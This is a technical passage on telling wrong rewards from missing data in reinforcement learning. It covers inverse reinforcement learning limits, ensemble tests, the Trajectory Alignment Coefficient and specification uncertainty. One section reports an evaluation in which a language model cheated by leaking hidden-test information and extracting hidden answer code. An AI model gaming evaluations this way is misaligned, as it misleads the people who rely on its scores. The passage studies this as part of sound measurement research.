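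This works only if the demonstrations vary in the right way. When the arm started from a different position, some people's routes away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from one such route, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a shorter path past the laptop, and including their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. If everyone had taken the longer route, nothing would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, agents in CoinRun had no reason to distinguish the coin from the wall beside it.

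Bobu and colleagues regard this as their biggest limitation. When a robot can represent more rewards, one of them is more likely to fit a given correction by accident, and the input has to be more varied before none of them fits. They add that one cannot tell from a low $\beta$ whether the features are wrong or the Boltzmann model describes people poorly. When people lowered the cup gradually, they may have been bad at minimising its total distance to the table, or they may never have meant that total by "close to the table".

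### Teaching the missing feature

A robot whose features may be inadequate could ask for full demonstrations and learn a reward directly from its raw sensor readings. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot instead ask for narrower input, called "feature traces", if $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold after a correction. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions.

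Along each trace the feature should steadily decrease, so any earlier state should score higher than any later one. The robot trains a small neural network on pairs of earlier and later states, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use for human comparisons.

A person needs to give only a few traces, because a trace of 20 states contains 190 pairs of states to train on. Ten traces give 1,900 pairs, plus 90 more from assuming that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it could not explain to set the weight.

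Bobu and colleagues report that this took less human input than learning from demonstrations and gave rewards that generalised better. They also suggest that the robot could train an ensemble of networks on the traces and request more traces where the networks disagree. Disagreement would be informative at that point because the person has already identified what is missing and the robot only needs more examples of it.

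The method is still limited by what the robot can sense. The robot's raw input was the positions of its joints and nearby objects and the orientation of its hand, so nobody could have taught it to be careful with hot coffee. Accidental correlations also made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, and the reported results use one or the other. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates how to combine them.

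### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, has limits even when no feature is missing. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which rewards an observer can distinguish when a person's choices follow a Boltzmann model exactly. In their version of the model, the person takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action if she acts optimally afterwards.

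They prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ now stands for any function of the state. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

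A commuter can go straight home or stop at a café first. Going straight home is worth 1, reaching the café is worth 0.9, and going home from the café is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 10$, she goes straight home 73 per cent of the time. The table compares this reward function with two alternatives.

| | Straight home | To the café | Café to home | Value of café route, $\gamma = 0.90$ | Value of café route, $\gamma = 0.91$ |
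|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternative A | 1 | 18.9 | −20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Alternative B | 1 | 19.1 | −20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Alternative A adds a large reward for reaching the café and subtracts a somewhat larger amount on the way home. At a discount factor of 0.9, the commuter's two options have the same values under Alternative A as under the true reward, so no amount of watching her choose would show an observer which of the two rewards she has.

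For many purposes this doesn't matter, because Skalse and Abate show that rewards which produce the same Boltzmann behaviour also rank all policies the same way, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It can matter if a robot trained on alternative A works in a town where the café never closes and the robot can stay there. Under A, staying is worth 18.9, since the robot never incurs the penalty of 20 for going home. Under the true reward, going straight home is still better.

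More observations of the commuter in the first town would not have prevented this, but observing her in the second might have, because the two rewards predict different behaviour there. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, which showed for a related model of choice that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

If the person always acts optimally, her behaviour reveals even less. Someone who always picks the best of three options never shows how she ranks the other two. Mistakes give information about that ranking if the observer knows how people make them.

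### A small error in the model of the person

An observer usually does not know exactly how a person makes choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model of choice is slightly wrong. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite order, and at about 0.5 they are more or less unrelated.

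They prove that if the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make any difference, and for any model of choice that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including optimal and Boltzmann behaviour.

Alternative B in the table shows how this happens. The commuter's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. At 0.91, alternative B gives the café route a value of 0.9, so it fits her behaviour perfectly. If the observer chooses alternative B and a robot then plans with the correct factor of 0.9, the café route is worth 1.1 and the robot takes it. In this example, a robot that also planned with 0.91 would still go straight home, but the theorem covers that case too, with other choices of the true reward. If the error were 0.001 instead of 0.01, reversing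 the ranking would require rewards of more than 100, and the theorem allows rewards of any size.

A second theorem gives the same result for the environment. Suppose a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands her directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If each leftward move earns the negative of the matching rightward move, then on a dry grid the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

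Assuming the wrong $\beta$ does not change the inferred ranking, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. If the observer assumes a $\beta$ of 5 for the commuter instead of 10, the gap between her two options appears to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, but their order is the same. Because scaling $\beta$ and scaling the reward have the same effect, Bobu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector so that they could compare different values of $\beta$. The unchanged ranking depends on $\beta$ being the same everywhere, which would not be true of a person who is clumsy only when reaching across a laptop.

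These are worst-case results, and the rewards that make the inference fail can look contrived, such as one that gives a commuter 19 points for arriving at a café and takes away 20 for leaving it. A learner that preferred small or simple rewards would probably reject alternative B. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the restricted set still contains the true reward. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them.

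Still, the assumption about discounting is wrong in practice by more than 0.01. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor. The 2025 concert example in the section on reward models involved a similar error about what people's judgements mean.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the model of the person from the same data simply by preferring the simplest combination of the two. The robot arm avoids this problem by assuming almost everything about the person in advance and estimating only $\beta$. That is probably why it can detect that a push does not fit, but cannot determine whether its features or its model of the person is wrong.

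## Tests that tell a wrong reward from missing data

The robot arm could detect that a push did not fit its assumptions, but not which assumption was wrong. An engineer with a misbehaving agent often starts with the same problem, but can also score old behaviour again, collect new data, change the reward or ask people what they meant. The cases described so far respond differently to these steps, even when their symptoms look alike.

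| Case | Symptom | Cause | Effect of more data | Effect of a changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the corridor | Ten agents split 5 to 5 | The reward omits the wet floor | Votes stay split | A penalty sends all ten the dry way |
| Gridworld obstacle | Votes split near a strange obstacle and on the diagonals | No training with that obstacle; equal returns on the diagonals | Should unite the votes near the obstacle only | Could unite the votes on the diagonals only |
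| Lava | The robot may drive in | Neither the reward nor the training maps covered lava | Helps only if the designer sees the result and scores lava | Helps if the robot can recognise lava |
| CoinRun | The agent runs past the coin | The coin always lay beside the wall in training | Levels with the coin elsewhere correct the agent | None needed |
| Reward model | Bad answers score highly | Too few human comparisons, or biased ones | Corrects random errors, confirms a shared bias | New instructions to the judges may remove a bias |
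| Robot arm | The arm carries the cup low after a push away from the person | No feature for distance from people | Varied pushes show that no candidate fits | A new feature lets the arm learn from the push |

The gridworld entries about data and rewards are expectations, because Eilers and colleagues changed only the obstacles. The kind of data also differs in almost every row (drives, maps, levels, comparisons, pushes), so advice to add data is incomplete unless it specifies which kind. It therefore makes sense to begin with a test that needs no data.

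### Comparing returns

One test compares the return (the total written reward) of the agent's behaviour with that of a behaviour people prefer, both from the same starting situation. If the preferred behaviour has the higher return, the reward ranks the two correctly and learning has failed. If it has the lower return, the reward is wrong. If the returns are equal, the reward is underspecified, because it ignores a difference that people care about.

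Comparing the rewards for the intended behavior and the observed behavior can help tell a wrong reward from a failure to learn. Jueng's agents fell into a nearby pit whether it was worth 5 points or 20. Walking to the goal earns more than falling into the 5-point pit, so in that case learning had failed. It earns less than falling into the 20-point pit, so in that case the reward was wrong.

Andrew Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, describes a version for an autonomous helicopter. The engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function and run a reinforcement learning algorithm in the simulator to minimise the cost. (A cost works like a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.) Here the cost is the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired one:

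$$J = \|x - x_{\text{desired}}\|^2.$$

The resulting controller flies much worse than the human pilot. The fault could lie in the simulator, the algorithm or the cost function.

Ng checks the simulator first. If the controller flies well in simulation but not in real life, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise he compares the human pilot's cost with the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost function. If the human's cost is equal or higher, the cost function is at fault, because minimising it does not produce good flight.

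Suppose the human hovers smoothly half a metre from the target, at a cost of 0.25, while the controller stays 0.2 metres away but shakes violently, at a cost of 0.04. The cost function is wrong because it ignores the shaking. If the controller instead drifted two metres away, its cost would be 4, and the problem would be in the algorithm.

When the returns are tied, Ng blames the cost function, which is reasonable because an underspecified reward is also misspecified. His simulator check is a useful addition to the comparison of returns. An inaccurate simulator reflects a gap in the engineers' knowledge of the real helicopter that more simulated flights would not fill.

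The comparison does not require a trained agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies it to reward functions for self-driving cars, using one trajectory that ends in a crash and one in which the car stays idle. Of the nine reward functions, seven scored the crash higher. A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 50 for a collision, a car that crashes after 60 metres scores 10 points, while a parked car scores 0.

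Learning can fail for reasons other than missing data, so a test that detects failure does not identify the cause. The Go-Right agent would get the same result, but it never left its end of the hallway because its model was too simple to predict the prize. An agent that explored poorly or stopped training too early would also get that result.

The engineer has to add up the rewards that each behaviour actually earns, rather than rely on the agent's value estimates. In CoinRun, these estimates were highest at the end wall, so someone who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the reward favours the wall. The comparison also has to use a level where the agent failed. In a training level the coin lies beside the wall, so both behaviours earn 10 points and a good reward looks underspecified.

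### Adding data where the agents disagree

If the comparison of returns indicates that learning is at fault, the engineer needs to know whether more data would help, and an ensemble can suggest where to collect it. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), a driving agent with an ensemble could indicate its uncertainty in situations far from its training. The researchers used this to block uncertain actions. They think guiding training towards situations where the agent's uncertainty is high may be an even more important use, but they did not test it.

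To use the procedure as a diagnostic, the engineer first records each ensemble member's vote and its value estimate for every action in a fixed set of test situations. The engineer then collects more data in the situations where the members' value estimates differ most. The agent should not choose its own actions during this collection, because a wrong reward may be the reason it avoided those situations. The engineer then trains a new ensemble on the enlarged data with the same settings, repeats the measurements, and compares the new votes and value estimates separately with the old ones.

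| Value spread | Votes | Likely cause of the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unite on the action people prefer | Missing data |
| Falls | Stay split | The reward scores the actions almost equally |
| Falls | Unite on an action people reject | A wrong reward, or an error that all members share |
| Stays high | Split or united | The wrong kind of data, or an inadequate model |

The more data the engineer adds, the further the spread should fall. If the estimates behaved like simple averages, four times as much data would halve their standard deviation, say from 0.2 to 0.1. Neural networks do not follow this rule exactly, but a standard deviation that stays at 0.2 after a fourfold increase suggests that the new data are not addressing the problem.

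Small changes in the vote mean very little. If ten agents each choose as if by coin toss, they split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so a change from 5–5 to 7–3 is no sign that data have helped. They split 9–1 or more unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time.

When the votes stay split although the values have converged, as at the fork, more data will not resolve the split, and the engineer should ask whether people care which action the agent takes. Delta to ID would subtract this disagreement whether or not they care. When the agents agree on an action people reject, another comparison of returns can usually separate the two explanations in the table. The reward is wrong if the rejected action really earns a higher return than the action people prefer, and if it earns a lower one, all the agents have made the same mistake.

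Agreement among an ensemble's members gives no assurance that the reward is correct. Eilers and colleagues define distributional shift as a change, between training and use, in the probability of the next state given the current state and action. This definition does not include the reward, so a detector that caught every such shift could still miss every error in the reward function.

### Comparing whole rankings

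A comparison of two behaviours may miss a fault that a third would reveal. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for a whole set of comparisons, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task ranks several trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the returns under the written reward give a second ranking of the same set. The coefficient measures how far the rankings agree:

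$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

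In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. If so, the person's ranking of the four options agrees with the reward's on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

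Changing the return for a crash shows how the formula treats a tie.

| Return for a crash | Average return of the gamble | Reward's view of gamble and parked car | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | Prefers the gamble | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | Indifferent | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | Prefers the parked car | 1 |

Without the gamble in the set, all three rewards would score a perfect 1, because each ranks the safe drive first and the crash last. The choice of trajectories therefore matters as much as the formula. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour, which they obtained from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the small environment they tested, coefficients from 12 trajectories (66 pairs) correlated highly with those from 1,200, but it is unclear whether 12 would be enough in a larger environment.

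The coefficient does not require a "true" reward, and multiplying the written reward by a positive number does not change it. Potential shaping, which an observer cannot detect from behaviour alone, does not change it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair start in the same state. Shaping changes every return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$, so the order of the returns in each pair stays the same.

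The proof assumes trajectories that never end. When clips are cut off after $T$ steps, the shaping also leaves a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where the clip stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20-step clips, $\gamma^T$ is still about 0.82. Ranking short clips under a shaped reward could therefore give a low coefficient only because the clips were cut off.

To test whether the coefficient helps in practice, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose reward functions for an agent on a 4 × 4 grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty. In each round, a participant studied a ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the real task.

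Participants who saw only the reward functions chose successfully 65 per cent of the time. With the coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent with a chart of the rankings as well. They also rated the work as less demanding, 1.96 against 3.19 on a seven-point scale. They finished in about half the time on average, though that difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time needed to produce a ranking.

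The study ranked outcomes using the task's own measure of success in place of an expert's judgment, so its results show what a good ranking can do. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) reports a harder test that used a person's own judgements. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. For each of 15 pairs of clips, they all saw which clip the expert preferred and both clips' returns under their current weights. Five participants could therefore compare the returns for every pair, and the other six could do this and also saw the coefficient.

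Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, the same as if one participant's reward had worked every time and the other four had always failed. The finding is still encouraging for anyone who would otherwise check pairs by eye. Both methods were slow, with participants changing the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

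The Lunar Lander study assumes that its eight features can express what the expert wants. If two clips have identical features but people prefer one of them, every choice of weights gives the clips the same score, so the coefficient cannot reach 1. When no weights produce a high coefficient, a feature may be missing, or the person may have ranked inconsistently. Low apparent rationality is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from a missing feature or a clumsy push.

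Muslimani, Du and colleagues also turn the coefficient into a training objective for reward models. They prove that, in the limit where this objective counts only the order of the two returns, random labelling errors do not change the best reward as long as fewer than half of the labels for each pair are wrong on average. The same condition separates random slips from a bias that most judges share in the example of the long answer with a mistake.

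### Varying the specification

A low coefficient shows that the reward misranks something, but the designers may not know what number would correct it. They can instead try a range of rewards they all consider defensible and see whether the conclusion changes. This often requires no new training, because they can rescore recorded behaviour under each version.

The car example shows how to compare uncertainty about the reward with uncertainty about the facts. Suppose a safe drive is still worth 10 and staying parked 0, but the designers disagree about how bad a crash is, and they estimate from their data that the chance of a crash is between 5 and 15 per cent. The table gives the average return from driving.

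| Points lost in a crash | 5 per cent chance | 10 per cent chance | 15 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 200 | −0.5 | −11 | −21.5 |

At 50 points the car should drive whatever the crash rate is, and at 200 it should stay parked whatever the rate is, so more data on crashes would not change either decision. At 90 points the decision depends on the crash rate, so data are worth collecting. Whether the car is missing data that matter to its decision therefore depends partly on the specification.

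A recent evaluation of a language model shows how much a scoring rule can affect the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

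| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but they would not determine whether a successful exploit should count as success, which depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone measuring how well the model can do the intended work has a reason to count exploits as failures, while someone measuring its resourcefulness might not.

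These are evaluation scores, not training rewards, so they do not show that any reward produced the cheating. The intervals in the upper two rows overlap between 13 and 40 hours, so it is unclear how far apart those two rules would be with more data. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement, and values beyond 270 hours are far outside the range where it trusts its tasks.

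In the middle row, a specification choice caused a shortage of data. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several informative long tasks had no data left, and the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end rose from 8 to almost 900. Specification and epistemic uncertainty can therefore interact even in a measurement that involves no training.

METR points out that cheating rates may also depend on prompts and task wording, so an evaluator could vary those too. But varying a specification can only show whether the conclusion depends on it. To choose between the versions, someone has to say what the measurement or reward was meant to capture.

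### Asking for clarification

Asking takes people's time, and an agent that asks about everything is not much use. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure specification uncertainty by calculating how much a prediction should improve if the person clarifies the request. Their work covers predictions, mainly answers from language models, and not reinforcement learning.

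They distinguish the request $x$ that a person makes from the intent $Z$ behind it. "Who won the race?" could refer to several races. Let $p_Z$ be the true probabilities of the possible outcomes once the intent is known, $p$ their average over the intents consistent with the request, and $q$ the model's prediction. If the model loses points according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, its expected loss is

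$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[H(p_Z)]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[\mathrm{KL}(p_Z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the outcomes, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The specification term is the expected improvement from learning the intent, and the epistemic term is the expected improvement from a better model that still sees only the original request. Neither learning the intent nor improving the model removes the residual aleatoric term.

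Suppose someone asks whether "the race" will start late, and two races that day are equally likely to be the one they mean. One has a 90 per cent chance of starting late and the other a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over both, the chance is 50 per cent, but the model predicts 70 per cent for "late" and 30 per cent for "on time". In bits, the three terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{residual aleatoric:}\quad & -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469,\\
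\text{specification:}\quad & 1 - 0.469 = 0.531,\\
\text{epistemic:}\quad & 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.126.
\end{aligned}$$

The total is 1.126 bits. Perfect training on the original question would move the prediction to 50 per cent and reduce the total by 0.126 bits. Asking which race the person means would remove another 0.531 bits, if the model then predicted correctly for that race.

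The standard decomposition combines the residual aleatoric and specification terms into 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer who reads "aleatoric" as "irreducible" would not try to reduce it, even though one question could halve it. Eilers and colleagues worried that unclear intent would look like a lack of training data, but here it looks like chance, so it can be mistaken for either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

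Even an unlimited number of records of requests and outcomes cannot separate the two parts of that bit. The records would look the same if only one race took place, with a 50 per cent chance of a late start, but then the specification term would be zero and no clarifying question would help. Vashurin and colleagues therefore need a separate source of possible intents, and for text they had another language model write five clarifications of each input.

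The tests of the measure used reading passages with the answer sentences removed, photographs with parts hidden, and questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear. The table gives detection scores for an ensemble of four different models. A score is the chance that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen underspecified input than for a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the photographs, the score compares images with large hidden areas to images with small ones.

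| Input | Specification term | Best standard measure | Standard epistemic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with sentences removed | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| The same kind of passages, read aloud | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Photographs with varied questions | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Photographs of single objects | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

(The standard epistemic measure comes from the original input without clarifications. The best standard measure may use them.)

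The specification term scored highest in every row, but its lead on written passages was less than one percentage point. Its lead was clearer on photographs and ambiguous questions, although a score of 0.60 would be too low for reliable detection. In two further ensembles, fine-tuned on factual questions, it scored 0.66 and 0.67 on the ambiguous questions.

The written passages also show that an incomplete specification can look like epistemic uncertainty. The four models disagreed more about passages with missing sentences, so the epistemic measure reached 0.71. When Vashurin and colleagues had the models answer from completed passages and averaged over the completions, the measure fell to 0.52. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from the models filling the gaps differently. This did not happen with the ambiguous questions, where the epistemic measure was slightly worse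 than guessing.

Invented completions helped much less than the original text. The ensemble answered 92 per cent of questions correctly from the full passages and 36 per cent from the damaged ones. Averaging over the invented completions raised the lower figure to only 47 per cent. The generator may also lead to an underestimate of specification uncertainty if its guesses are less varied than people's real intents, or an overestimate if the guesses are implausible.

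A reward designer could treat candidate rewards as the possible intents. Suppose the car has a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and a crash is equally likely to be worth −50 or −200. The expected return from driving is then 4 or −11, which averages −3.5, so the car should stay parked for a return of 0. If the designer first says which value is right, the car can drive if it is −50 and stay parked if it is −200. Its average return is then 2, so asking the designer is worth 2 points. If the candidates were −100 and −200, the expected return from driving would be −1 or −11, so the car would stay parked either way and asking would be worth nothing.

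Like the generator of clarifications, this calculation can go wrong if the right value is not among the candidates. A useful question may then look worthless.

### Mixed causes and false verdicts

These tests are easiest to interpret when there is only one problem, but often there is more than one. In the example of the fork with the misplaced decimal point, the wrong reward caused a real shortage of data. Supplying the data reduced the value spread but didn't correct the route, so only someone who examined the agent's behaviour could tell that something else was wrong.

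Missing data can also hide a wrong reward, as when the half-trained robot went around the vase by luck. If people rate the agent's behaviour lower as its return under the written reward rises, that is strong evidence that the reward is wrong.

Changing the reward can improve an agent's behavior even if the old reward was correct, because the new reward may be easier to learn from, like the novelty bonus that helped the agents on the invisible path. Comparing returns under the *old* reward helps avoid mistaking this improvement for evidence that the old reward was wrong.

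Finding that a learned reward is wrong does not rule out missing data, because the reward model may have been trained on too few human comparisons. The engineer then has to repeat the data test on the reward model, adding comparisons instead of experience. This means training several reward models on increasing numbers of comparisons and tracking the scores they give to the good answer and the bad one. If the good answer overtakes the bad one, comparisons were missing. If the bad answer's lead becomes steadier, either the judges favour it or the reward model cannot represent the difference between the two answers.

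In the lava example, the result of the comparison may depend on chance, because the robot's perception system has no proper label for lava. If the system happens to label lava as grass, the detour might score higher, and the reward would pass the test even though it doesn't account for lava. Scoring the same trajectory with each label the system might plausibly give lava would show that the result depends on the label.

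All five tests rely on people to recognise good behaviour. If judges see only photographs of the floor, they will rank a robot that hid the rubbish under the rug above one that left a little behind. The written reward may give the same ranking, so that the correlation coefficient is 1, the ensemble shows no disagreement and the robot has no reason to ask a person. The tests would then miss the error unless someone looked under the rug.

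### A delivery robot on the wrong ward

This example is invented, but it has the same ambiguity that makes real failures hard to diagnose. A hospital robot carries samples to a laboratory at night. It can go through a ward or along a service corridor. Staff want it to use the corridor so that patients can sleep, but it keeps going through the ward. Six of the ten agents in the ensemble choose the ward, and four choose the corridor. The written reward is 10 points for a delivery, minus 0.05 for each second, without discounting.

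On a night when the corridor is clear, a staff member drives the robot along it in 60 seconds, for a return of $10 - 60 \times 0.05 = 7.0$. The robot's own trip through the ward takes 64 seconds and returns 6.8. The corridor is the preferred route and scores higher, so learning has failed. The ten agents' estimates of the corridor's return range from 5.6 to 8.1, which suggests they have too little data on it. After 300 forced trips along the corridor, the estimates range from 6.9 to 7.1, and all ten agents choose it.

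This looks like a clear case of missing data, and the engineers might reasonably stop investigating. A week later, a nurse finds the robot on the ward again. According to the logs, a trolley was blocking the corridor and would have been gone in 40 seconds. Staff say the robot should have waited, but waiting would have returned 5.0, compared with 6.8 for the ward, so the reward is wrong in this situation.

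The engineers now ask staff to rank five trips that start from the same place.

| Trip | Seconds | Written return | Staff ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 60 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Corridor after a 40-second wait | 100 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Through the ward | 64 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Corridor after a 120-second wait | 180 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Return without delivering | 60 | −3.0 | 5 |

The reward ranks one pair out of ten differently from the staff, so the coefficient is 0.8. The obvious correction is a penalty $c$ for entering the ward at night. It must be more than 1.8 to put the ward below the short wait, and less than 5.8 to keep it above the long wait. Any value in between gives a coefficient of 1, but the robot will wait up to $4 + 20c$ seconds rather than enter the ward, so its limit could be anywhere from 40 to 120 seconds depending on the value chosen.

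More trips will not narrow that range, because the disagreement is about patients' sleep, not the corridor. The engineers can narrow it by asking staff whether the robot should wait for a trolley that needs 80 seconds to clear. If staff say yes, $c$ must be above 3.8, and asking about 100 seconds would narrow the range further.

The engineers then must run the data test again with the new reward. The robot needs a clock in its input, or it cannot learn a penalty that applies only at night. It also has to judge how long a trolley will block the corridor, which hardly mattered when it could go through the ward without a penalty. The logs contain only a few blocked corridors, so the ten agents may well disagree about whether to wait, and this time more data should help.
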